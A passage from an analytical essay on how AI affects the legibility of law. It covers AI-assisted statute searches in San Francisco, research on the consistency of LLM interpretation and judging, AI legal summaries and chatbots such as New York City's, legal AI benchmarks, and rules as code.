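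The Stanford team's tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), represents a legal code with its hierarchy, definitions and cross-references, so that an LLM can read each provision in context. The LLM then compares every provision with a lawyer's description of what she is looking for. A keyword search for "report" would miss a clause that tells a department to "inform the Board in writing each year", but a system that reads for meaning could find it.

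The team first used STARA to find out how many commissions San Francisco had, a number the city itself could not give. The tool found all 113 on the city attorney's list and more than 30 others. It then searched for every report that the law requires city departments to write, and found 528. An ordinary law could not change about 40 of these requirements, mostly because they were in the city charter or came from a ballot measure. City attorneys went through the remaining 488 with the departments responsible. Some departments had not known that they owed a report, and others explained why an apparently obsolete one was still useful.

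This produced a 362-page ordinance. The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, restored some of the reports and passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026. The final version deleted or consolidated 174 requirements, a third of the total. The search and the consultation with departments had taken about two months, and public hearings and debate took another 13 months. David Chiu, the city attorney, said his office would never have attempted the project without STARA.

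This is much better evidence than Ohio's that AI can make new reforms possible, because nobody had a complete list before. It is less clear how much the reform improved legibility. The reports were mainly a burden on officials, and many residents would never have come across the rules that required them. The Planning Department wasn't producing about half of its recurring reports, and it knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by about 40%, and nobody noticed the error. But an unread report can become important when a scandal breaks, so ending it could do harm that a count of deleted rules doesn't include.

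The human review also protected the city from bad deletions. Ho and colleagues describe a pilot at the US housing department. According to an employee, AI misread some rules there and flagged them as going beyond the statute. Deleting a valid rule would shorten the code but make people's legal position less clear.

### Which way the balance is likely to go

AI is more likely to simplify law when the people a rule burdens can get lawmakers' attention. San Francisco's departments were spending staff time on the reports, and they could go directly to the people drafting the ordinance. A complicated rule burdens taxpayers much less when they have software, so they have less reason to complain about it.

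In the earlier model, cheaper reading could cancel out the benefit of better searches. Suppose an obsolete provision costs readers $400,000 and lawmakers feel a tenth of that, so repealing it is worth $40,000 to them. If finding and repealing it costs $60,000, they leave it alone. If AI cuts that cost to $15,000, they repeal it. But if AI also cuts the readers' cost to $100,000, repeal is worth only $10,000 to lawmakers, less than the $15,000 it would cost, so they leave the provision in place.

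Rules are also easier to repeal when nobody wants to keep them. Few people will defend the rules for a defunct lottery game, but the beneficiaries of a tax break will fight for it. Reporting requirements are fairly easy to remove one at a time, while an exception in a permit scheme may interact with dozens of other provisions that lawyers must then rewrite. AI could therefore remove a great deal of obsolete text while lawmakers add exceptions to rules still in force, and the law could become shorter overall but harder to use.

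Legislatures add rules every year but tend to clean them up only occasionally. The number of reports San Francisco requires nearly tripled between 2005 and 2025. At that rate, the city would be back to 528 required reports in seven or eight years. Ho and colleagues propose permanent "Sludge Units", which would find obsolete laws and send packages of repeals to Congress for a yes-or-no vote without amendments. This would make clean-ups regular, but each package could be too long for legislators to review properly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this objection in San Francisco's case.

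Warnings about complexity have done little to slow additions to the law. In 1998 Congress ordered its tax staff to analyse the complexity of widely applicable tax bills. When the staff analysed the 2001 tax cuts, they warned that the alternative minimum tax would reach about 18 million more returns by 2010. Congress passed the cuts anyway, though it later made annual fixes that kept the number down. The tax agency was also supposed to report on complexity every year but had done so only once by 2010.

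Zelenak therefore wants Congress to restrain itself. His test is whether someone with ordinary finances, basic arithmetic skills and a calculator could easily complete her own tax return by hand. He doesn't expect people to give up their software. If Congress chose to apply the test, it would have to consider how hard a rule is to understand, even after software had made the rule easy to follow.

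## How AI systems interpret and apply law

A rule can be short, plain and easy to calculate and still leave people unsure how an official or a court will apply it. In 2024 a US appeals court considered the case of a contractor whose insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". He had put an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and their daughter hurt herself on it. Although "landscaping" is a familiar word, he could not tell from it whether the insurer had to pay.

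In one case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed their answers in a separate opinion, although the word's meaning did not decide the case. He later asked them about "physically restrained" in a case about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as restraint. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges now use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). The more weight judges and officials give to these tools, the more citizens have to predict a model's output as well as interpret the text of the law.

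### One speeding case, from the facts to the reasons

Suppose the law requires drivers to travel at a "reasonable speed", and the transport agency uses an LLM to decide contested fines. A driver drove past a school at 45 kilometres an hour on a wet road.

The model receives the case as a written file. The officer noted the rain and the school but not that the school had closed for the summer. A reviewer who compares the decision with the file will find nothing wrong, and she would have to talk to the driver to learn that the school was closed. A human judge can also get an incomplete file, but a driver in a courtroom can interrupt to supply the missing fact.

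An agency that uses an AI model to apply a speeding statute also gives the model instructions, known as the prompt. They might read: "Decide whether the speed was reasonable. Where the evidence is unclear, give priority to road safety." The second sentence resolves any doubt against the driver, and no legislature voted for it. If the agency keeps its prompts confidential, a reviewer who checks the decision against the statute sees only part of the rule that the model applied.

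An LLM generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Suppose an LLM deciding a driver's case gives "unreasonable" a probability of 55% and "reasonable" 45%. If the software always takes the likelier word, the driver loses every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, she wins in about 45 runs out of 100. Either way, the letter she receives would not reveal how close the case was. Models that reason at length before they answer are harder to describe this way, but their answers can also vary between runs.

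The letter would contain reasons, for instance that wet roads lengthen braking distances and that children run into the street. These are good reasons, but they may not explain the result. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said of AI systems in an April 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He thinks human judges' published reasons also don't match how they really decide.

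A reviewer can test an LLM's decision in a way that isn't possible with a judge's, by running the same file again with one fact changed. For example, if a driver lost a case in which it was raining, and still loses when the facts are changed to a dry road, the rain was not necessary to the result. This test requires the original prompt, settings and model version, so an agency that has since replaced its model may be unable to repeat the decision.

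### How much depends on the wording of the question

Newsom consulted chatbots because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing and so might predict how people use words. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not ask chatbots such questions about word use directly. They tried to provoke biased answers and found that extremely subtle changes to a judge's question could reverse the result. A judge could make such a change without noticing.

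That demonstration used only two disputes. The law professor Jonathan Choi ran a larger test with five disputes and 2,000 paraphrases of each. If a model understood a dispute and interpreted it consistently, the paraphrases should have made little difference to its answers. But Choi found that the answers depended heavily on how he worded the question, which model he used and how he converted its output into a verdict.

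*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented disputes over insurance claims, such as whether a satellite navigation device inside a car is a car "accessory". Each model received every dispute in nine forms. Two of these were the same question about whether the policy covered the claim, except that one ended "yes or no" and the other "no or yes". In other forms, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement, or the order of two options was swapped. These changes often altered the models' answers, although none of them affects what the policy covers.

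The team also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 people who had been asked about the same claims in an earlier survey. The models' answers correlated at most moderately with the human ones, and only for some models and some forms of the question. Because a model's answer can change with the form of the question, a lawyer could try all nine forms and show the court the answer that favoured her client.

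A judge would probably get better results from a current model. Fourteen of the 15 models tested had publicly downloadable weights, the other was GPT-4, and all are now old. The researchers also measured the first word of each answer, so the models could not work through the problem before answering. Purushothama and colleagues accept that judges would probably ask differently.

Waldon and colleagues suggest that a judge could more safely ask a chatbot for arguments about a word's meaning that she may have overlooked. She can assess an argument by reading it, which she cannot do with a bare "yes", so a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes of her time.

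### Newer models and hidden contract terms

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein, 2026) argues that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Part of its case is that no experiment can show whether a model has interpreted a legal text correctly, because nobody has a set of correct interpretations to check the model's against. This objection is more fundamental than the criticism that models give unstable answers.

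In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, and the hidden clause supplied the correct answer. In one case, a rapper had to cancel a concert after a fall, and the question was whether his booking agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

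Across three such contracts, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading LLMs 88% on average. Guessing would have given 25%. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts. When the researchers rewrote terms elsewhere in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied, so the predictions depended on the contract's own text and not only on what contracts usually contain.

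Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and a third from the particular wording. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, which was still better than any group of people. If the same holds for statutes, models will be least reliable where a legislature has deliberately departed from the usual rule, which is also where readers most need interpretation to follow the text.

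These results are the best evidence so far that recent models can read legal documents well. They don't cover vague statutes, because no hidden clause settles whether 45 kilometres an hour was reasonable. The models also chose from a fixed list of answers, so the difference from earlier results may be due to the task as much as to better models.

### Whether AI applies law more consistently than judges

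Supporters of AI judging can reply that human judges are unpredictable too. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated other researchers' experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which followed precedent, much as law students had. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked. Posner reported in his lecture that in a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

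Judges who follow the statute and earlier cases make the law more legible, because a driver who reads those sources can predict their decisions more easily than those of a judge moved by her life story. But Posner doubts that rigid rule-following makes a good judge, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's view that the ability to depart from rules is one of human judges' strengths. A judge who applied a 50 km/h speed limit strictly would fine a driver who was rushing a dying passenger to hospital, a predictable result that few people would want.

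Consistency in sentencing is easier to measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This is easy to do when judges disagree. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, their sentences differ from the 6-month average by 2.4 months on average, while a model that gives 7 months differs by only one. The model would score well even if the judge who gave 2 months had noticed something that the others missed.

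A model can also be consistent with itself while disagreeing with other models. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test of whether models would advise breaking a contract. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that must be kept or a choice between performing and paying damages. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. That gap is too large to dismiss as noise, though Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI. If models differ like this on questions of law, an agency that switches AI supplier could change how it applies a statute even though the text stayed the same, and nobody would have to publish the change.

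### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

Before a rule takes effect, its drafter would like to know how much readers will disagree about it. The Italian measure, which counts how often the highest court overruled lower ones, is available only after years of litigation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents a much faster measure for the written rules that guide AI systems. A set of "reasonable interpreters" reads a rule and a situation, and each one judges whether the conduct complied. The disagreement is the Shannon entropy of their verdicts, the same formula that other researchers apply to the words of a statute. With two possible verdicts, it runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the interpreters split evenly.

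Suppose twelve interpreters consider the driver at 45 on the wet road, and nine find her speed unreasonable. The disagreement is

−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.81

If all twelve agree that driving at 90 past the school was unreasonable and that driving at 30 on a dry, empty road was reasonable, those two cases score 0 and the average for the three cases is 0.27. The average depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose, because a list of easy cases would make almost any rule look clear.

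The study by He and colleagues tested how LLMs interpret 56 rules, adapted from a constitution for Claude, in real conversations between people and chatbots. One panel had five different models. The other was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, given twelve different instructions for interpreting the rules, such as reading them narrowly or broadly. Most of the instructions came from canons, the rules of thumb courts use to interpret statutes. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations tested. Giving all five the same interpretive instruction usually reduced the disagreement, but the best instruction differed from rule to rule.

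He and colleagues then used a smaller model to reword five rules that had divided the twelve interpreters. The model worked from conversations that had caused a lot of disagreement, and the team tested the reworded rules on 5,000 other conversations.

| Original rule for a response (shortened) | Reworded rule (shortened) | Average disagreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone torture or slavery | 0.265 → 0.027 |
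| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Not infringe anyone's privacy or property rights | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 → 0.016 |

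A conversation scores 0.41 when one of twelve interpreters dissents. The rule on threats to humanity started at about that score, equivalent to one interpreter dissenting in every conversation. Its final score is equivalent to one interpreter dissenting in 8% of conversations and none dissenting in the rest.

Some of this agreement may have come from the new rule requiring less. The original rule called for opposing torture, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's reply about cooking pasta satisfies it. The reply plainly satisfies the new rule, which only forbids supporting torture. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a legislature that had voted for a duty to oppose torture would have ended up with a weaker law.

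He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a new wording matches what the rule's makers intended. Twelve prompts to one model are a poor substitute for twelve people, and low disagreement among the model's answers doesn't show that drivers or judges would agree. I think the method is more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. A drafter could test a speeding bill on a thousand invented journeys and send those on which the interpreters disagreed to legislative counsel, who could ask the bill's sponsor which result she wanted.

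### Instructions tailored to each case

Lawmakers could instead try to settle every case in advance. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that technology will make this possible through what they call microdirectives. The legislature sets a general goal, and software works out what it requires in each situation and gives the person concerned a simple instruction in time to follow it. A speeding law might set a maximum risk of injury, and a driver's dashboard would show a limit of 43 kilometres an hour.

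This is better than a "reasonable speed" rule for a driver who only wants to comply, because she knows her limit in advance. The legislature would also have to state how much risk it accepts, which most speed limits don't specify.

The instruction is public in the limited sense that the driver can see the number, but as with the electronic speed limit sign, she has no way to check it. Publishing the legislature's goal would not help much, because most of the policy would be in the steps between the goal and the number, such as how the software weighs a cyclist's safety against a lorry's delay. Publishing the code would help experts but few drivers.

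Whether microdirectives are general depends on what the software takes into account. If every driver in the same kind of car on the same wet road gets a speed limit of 43, the law still applies to classes of people, though very small ones, and drivers can still compare their limits. If the software also uses each driver's age, accident record and sleep the night before, a driver may have nobody to compare limits with. Kolt's objection that rules which adapt in real time amount to arbitrary power is much stronger against this personal version.

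An agency could make the system easier to follow by publishing a short list of factors and how much each one changes the limit, for example that rain lowers it by ten. It could also change the list only on fixed dates. But the more it did this, the closer the system would come to an ordinary speed limit with a few exceptions, and the less the agency would gain from the software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great damage with a much simpler calculation and no LLM. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took yearly income from tax records and assumed the person had earned it evenly through the year unless they supplied better evidence.

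Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The scheme would therefore treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would be asked to repay benefits she was entitled to.

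The mistake is obvious once someone writes out the calculation. But the letters did not make the method clear, and people had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be years old. Many could not find their payslips, and many people paid the debt.

Some people challenged their debts, and from 2017 members of an administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions and the government did not appeal them, so other recipients had no public ruling to rely on. In November 2019 the government finally conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

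Clearer legislation would not have prevented this, because the law already tied payments to fortnightly income and the scheme departed from it. Consistency would not have prevented it either, because the scheme made the same assumption about everyone who could not disprove it. Many people could have found the error themselves if each letter had included the line "we have assumed you earned $1,000 in each of these fortnights". An agency using an LLM might be unable to provide such a line, because there may be no single step in the model's working that corresponds to the mistaken assumption.

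### Whose intention counts in a law that AI wrote

When the words of a statute leave a case open, courts often ask what the legislature intended. *The Death of the Legal Author*, by the legal philosophers Julieta Rabanos and Bojan Spaić, considers what happens when an LLM wrote the words. Rabanos and Spaić argue that an LLM has no intentions, but that its text can still be law because law never needed an author's intention. Custom, for instance, can become law without anyone having set out to create it.

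In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill to regulate AI, and included a clause attributing any errors to the human authors instead of the model. The clause settles who is to blame for errors, but it doesn't help a judge decide what an unclear sentence means.

The staffer who drafted the bill on speed limiters asked a chatbot for a $1,000 benefit, and it wrote a tax deduction that saves a typical driver $220. Her prompt is the best evidence of what she wanted, but the legislature did not vote on it and may never have seen it. A judge who looks for a law's purpose would give more weight to a sponsor's speech promising drivers $1,000 than to the prompt. A textualist, who asks what the words would convey to an ordinary reader, would say that the driver gets a deduction. Textualism dominates statutory cases in the US Supreme Court, so AI drafting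 may cause fewer problems for American courts than for courts that give more weight to purpose.

When a court looks for the intention behind a law that a chatbot drafted, the best candidate seems to be the intention of the legislators who passed it. Courts already credit legislators with words that counsel or lobbyists wrote, and adopting a chatbot's words is not very different if some of the members understood them. If none of them did, a court that searched for their intention would be making one up. A judge would be more honest if she admitted that the legislature had left the question open and explained her own answer.

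### When the drafter and the judge use the same model

A judge who finds no human intention behind a clause might ask an LLM what it means. Kolt points out that the AI agent that drafts legislation and the one that writes judgments may run on the same base model, because there are only a few leading models. Both agents would then inherit that model's values and patterns of reasoning. Kolt calls the possible result a "legal monoculture", in which one model's quirks spread through the law and make it biased and brittle.

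The danger for human readers is that a law could be unclear to them but look clear to the AI systems that draft and apply it. Suppose the speed-limiter bill gives the deduction to "a driver who installs a device in her car" and doesn't mention leased cars. The drafting model may have left them out because "her car" almost always meant one she owned in its training data. A judging model built on the same data would probably read the clause the same way. The measure from He and colleagues could come out at zero if all the interpreters were versions of that model. A woman who leases her car could not tell from the text that she doesn't qualify.

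Using a model from another company might not solve this. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models repeatedly gave the same answers about hidden contract terms. Those answers were mostly right, but models that share expectations about what is normal could also share mistakes. Rizner's results on breach of contract show that models can also disagree sharply. A court would therefore need to test how independent two models are on the kind of question it faces.

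A court that uses a second AI model to check the first could test both on cases whose answers lawyers have already settled. If each model is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1%. If both are wrong in 8%, the second model misses four-fifths of the first one's mistakes, and the court needs a different kind of check.

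## AI summaries and explanations of law

If an AI system could accurately explain any law to anyone who asked, it would matter much less how the law was written. A driver could paste in her speeding notice and ask what she owed, what a word meant, or what would happen if she did nothing. A printed leaflet can't answer questions about her own case, and many people can't afford a lawyer. Legislatures could make law as complicated as its subject required, and people could still find out how it applied to them.

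McQue reports that Vermont representative Monique Priestley already uses LLMs to turn long bills into a few clear sentences about the problem and how the bill would address it. The summaries are for constituents and for colleagues whose support she wants. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff, so without AI many of their bills might never get a plain-language summary.

Some evidence also suggests that the explanations could be good enough. In a 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, both specialist and general AI tools answered legal research questions at least as accurately as lawyers, according to LawSites (2025).

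### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the speeding law contains this rule:

> A driver who pays within fourteen days after receiving a speeding notice owes only half the penalty. This discount does not apply if the driver received another speeding notice in the previous twelve months, or if the offence took place near a school.

An AI system might summarise the rule as "Pay within fourteen days and you will owe only half." This is clearer than the rule, but it is wrong for some drivers. Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers who receive notices, 120 had another notice in the past year, 80 were speeding near a school, and 20 are in both groups. The exceptions then cover 120 + 80 − 20 = 180 drivers. The summary doesn't mention these exceptions, so a driver in this group can't tell that it is wrong for her. If the penalty is $200 and she trusts the summary, she will pay $100 and think the matter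 is closed when she still owes $100.

The summary could instead be that drivers "may" owe only half. That is true for everyone, but no driver could work out from it how much to pay. Adding the two exceptions back would solve the problem here, but with twenty exceptions, the summary would be almost as long as the rule.

A chatbot could avoid this problem by asking the driver whether she has had another notice this year and where she was speeding. It could then give her the right amount and leave out only the exceptions that don't affect her. This is the main advantage of a chatbot over a leaflet, but it depends on the chatbot asking the right questions. A tailored answer is less useful to a legislator voting on the discount, who needs to know about all 180 drivers.

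*JUDGEBERT* (2025) describes a ten-point scale for how well a simplified text preserves legal meaning. Versions that seem to keep the details and exceptions score 7 to 10, those that slightly misrepresent the law score 2 to 6, and those that are obviously wrong score 1. The half-price summary would probably score between 2 and 6, even though it is easy to read, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade below 4.

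In *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025) looked at legal and official texts that ChatGPT and similar tools had simplified. They concluded that the tools could greatly simplify a text but could not take its legal implications into account. They discuss selected examples and give no error rate, so their work does not show how often current models make this kind of mistake.

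Readers may not notice such mistakes in a well-written summary. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare human summaries with those of five LLMs, using five collections of documents that included European Union laws. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but the GPT and Claude summaries as more coherent. A citizen who has not read the law can judge a summary's coherence more easily than its faithfulness. The raters were not legal experts, only one of the five collections contained legal texts, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

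Less than 3% of the AI bill summaries in the Congressional Research Service's trial passed. The trial covered 3,000 summaries, according to Legis1, so fewer than 90 met the standard. The service's director told Congress that $1.6 million would help pay for AI staff and a specialised model to improve accuracy, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The result would be easier to interpret if the service also reported how many of its own analysts' first drafts meet the same standard.

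### Simplexity

Governments were simplifying law for the public long before LLMs existed. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) coined that word for official explanations that present complex law as if it were simple, without changing the law. Their main example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In *Simplicity Lost* (2022), they explain that IRS publications often omit exceptions, add the agency's own interpretation and present disputed law as clear rules.

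The IRS also has an online Interactive Tax Assistant, which long predates ChatGPT. A taxpayer picks a question, such as whether she can deduct her medical expenses, answers further questions and receives a result. Blank and Osofsky think such answers are especially persuasive because they are instant, personal and free of qualifications. An LLM's answers can be persuasive for the same reasons, on any subject.

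When the guidance and the law differ, the person who relied on the guidance usually bears the loss. If an IRS publication leaves out an exception that would have helped a taxpayer, she pays too much and may never find out. If it leaves out a limit on a deduction, she may claim too much and get a bill later, because courts apply the statute, not the publication. A richer taxpayer has an accountant who reads the statute, so Blank and Osofsky object that simplexity gives less reliable law to people without advisers. A cheap AI assistant could reduce this unfairness if it worked from the statute, but it could also repeat errors in the official guidance.

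Blank and Osofsky partly blame Congress, which writes the rules that the IRS has to explain. They suggest that Congress examine where the agency's explanations depart from the law. This would show legislators which rules are hard to explain both briefly and correctly.

Pressure for shorter guidance can make the problem worse. Cauble (2019) warns that an agency can shorten its guidance by leaving out details, caveats and exceptions. An agency that told its chatbot to keep every answer under 50 words would create the same pressure.

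### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. Within months, journalists found that it was advising people to break the law. According to the journalist Wilkins, it told employers they could take part of their workers' tips and told shop owners they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online.

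The city then told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice, according to The Markup (2024). That disclaimer defeated much of the chatbot's purpose, because a shop owner who could easily check the rules herself would have had less need to ask. The city later seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. The Markup (2026) reports that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, under Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani.

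The 2024 errors reveal little about current models, and they may also reflect poor management. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had mismanaged the wider project, MyCity. The case is more useful for showing how errors come to light. Journalists could test the city's chatbot because it was open to the public, but nobody else sees the answer a driver gets in a private conversation.

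### How often current tools are wrong

One of the most recent measurements is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). It gives AI models questions about US law that practising lawyers wrote, and lets the models search case law and the web. An answer passes only if it contains every point the lawyers listed as essential, about nine on average. The results on 5 November 2026 were:

| Type of question | Average pass rate, all models |
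|---|---|
| All questions | 28.4% |
| How regulations work together | 37.8% |
| Meaning of a statute | 26.4% |
| Reconciling several legal sources | 20.7% |
| Family law | 15.9% |

The averages include many small and older models. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8% of all questions and 45.5% of the family law questions, of which there were only 22.

With a pass rate of 56%, some of the 44% of answers that failed may still have been mostly right. A model with an independent 94% chance of getting each of ten essential points right would pass only 54% of the time. Vals AI uses the strict score because a partly correct legal answer may seem sound while leaving out something critical, which can make it more dangerous than a wrong one. The half-price summary is an answer of this kind. It could still be useful to a lawyer who plans to check it, but might not be to a driver who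 plans to act on it.

The strict scoring also helps explain why these results look much worse than those of the 2025 study. That study counted an answer as accurate if it was "substantially correct", according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI's published results for the newer test don't include human lawyers, who might also miss an essential point in many answers.

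The lawyers who wrote the newer test's questions had already picked out the relevant facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a good score on such questions shows little about how well AI serves people who have no lawyer to pick out the facts for them.

For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues took 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence, rewrote each client's problem in the first person, and put it to 23 chatbots. In the United States, anyone may generally give legal information, but only lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. The chatbots applied the law to the client's situation in 58.4% of 26,910 responses, and newer models did so more often. This figure counts good advice as well as bad, so it is not an error rate. A chatbot would also have to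 apply the law to people's own situations to make complex law usable.

The study's evidence on quality comes from four lawyers, who each read ten conversations. They found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous, and criticised the chatbots for not asking about important facts. For example, when homeowners wanted to stop a forced sale, chatbots including Claude Fable 5 suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. One lawyer would first have asked about the owner's finances, because the owner might do better to use the resulting delay to sell the house herself. A chatbot that made the same kind of mistake with a driver would not ask about her earlier notices and would give her the wrong amount.

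The study's forty conversations show that current chatbots make these mistakes, but they are too few to establish how often. The study also didn't compare the chatbots with human advisers or with getting no advice. Counts of known failures don't give an error rate either. Escher and colleagues cite a database that listed 2,199 court cases involving AI hallucinations, such as invented precedents, by October 2026, but nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors or how many errors went unnoticed.

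### Why outsiders can't easily judge these tools

In *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that there is very little public information about how well legal AI products work. They call this a lack of "legibility", meaning missing performance data rather than unclear law. A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems, and its designers can change the result a great deal by choosing different tasks, questions or scoring rules.

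A dispute over a Thomson Reuters research tool shows how hard it is to verify the accuracy of AI legal tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial legal research tools, and this one hallucinated on 33% of the questions. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be right if the company used easier questions, but it didn't publish its questions, so nobody outside could check. These results are too old to describe today's products, but the same dispute could easily arise over a new one.

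Another company, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy of more than 94% on a Stanford benchmark. The task was to tell whether one court decision explicitly overruled another. A customer who saw only the advertised figure would have had no reason to suspect that the task was easy, but Guha and colleagues point out that very simple software, which ignores word order, does almost perfectly on it.

Guha and colleagues find that no group is well placed to run the tests alone. AI vendors have the money and skill, but they want to sell their products. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that finds a good one has a reason not to tell its competitors. Academics are more independent, but they often lack access to the products and usually have to publish their test questions, which developers can then train on. Public bodies could act in everyone's interest but mostly lack the expertise. Law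 also varies by place and over time, so thoroughly testing answers about eviction could require new questions for every county, every year.

Vendors can also decline to take part. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that the market leaders were absent from the 2025 study in which AI matched or beat lawyers, and that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published. The published results therefore came only from companies willing to publish them. The newer Vals AI test covers 91 models but gives them a standard set of research tools, so a driver using a consumer app or a law firm using a commercial product may get different answers from the same model.

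If money is short, Guha and colleagues would start by testing the chatbots that people without lawyers use, on subjects such as bankruptcy, housing and child custody. This seems the right priority because a tenant facing eviction, unlike a law firm, has no old cases with known answers on which to try out a tool. With more money, an independent body could run regular tests on questions it kept secret, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for facial recognition.

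### Contesting a decision and casting a vote

An AI assistant can make law easier to use without making the law itself more legible. Suppose a transport agency demands another $100 from a driver who took a half-price discount. An assistant could find the exception the agency relied on, explain it and draft an objection. That would help someone who would otherwise have given up.

A tribunal will apply the statute, not an AI assistant's explanation of it. If a driver relies on an exception that is a single clear sentence, she can check the explanation in a minute and show the tribunal the words that support her. If the exception depends on six provisions and a schedule, she may only be able to repeat what the assistant told her. When the agency's lawyer disagrees, the driver won't know whether to give up or appeal. She could ask a second assistant, but it might agree with the first only because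 both use the same model.

Members of Congress often depend on party leaders to explain bills, and an AI assistant gives them another source. A member could ask which drivers would lose a discount under a bill, then check the answer against the clause the assistant cites. This is much safer than relying on a general summary, but she has to ask the right questions. Priestley told McQue that chatbots' tendency to agree with users is a particular problem for legislators, who are often trying to build a case for a bill.

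A legislator who relies on an AI summary still votes on the whole text, including any exceptions the summary left out. Her colleagues may have read different AI summaries, so they could spend a debate arguing about what the bill does instead of whether it is a good idea. They could settle that by reading the disputed clause together, but only if they could understand it.

Priestley says she never relies entirely on AI and has another person look at what she develops with it. That person can catch a missing exception only by reading and understanding the bill itself.

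## Publishing law as computer code alongside text

"Rules as code" means publishing a machine-executable version of a law, such as a program that calculates what a driver owes, alongside the law's ordinary text. Like an AI summary of the law, the program can leave out an exception. Readers of a summary may not notice, but anyone with a copy of the program can run it on invented cases and find the omission.

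Governments already turn a great deal of law into software, but outsiders can rarely inspect it. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how France calculated income tax with 80,000 lines of code that only a handful of experts could audit, written in a language dating from 1990. The paper also describes harm from faulty legal software. Failed attempts to modernise France's military payroll system, which handled 174 bonuses and supplements, left some families with a pay cheque for three cents. An error by the US tax agency gave nearly a million Americans the wrong Covid relief payment, or none.

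### Encoding the speeding discount

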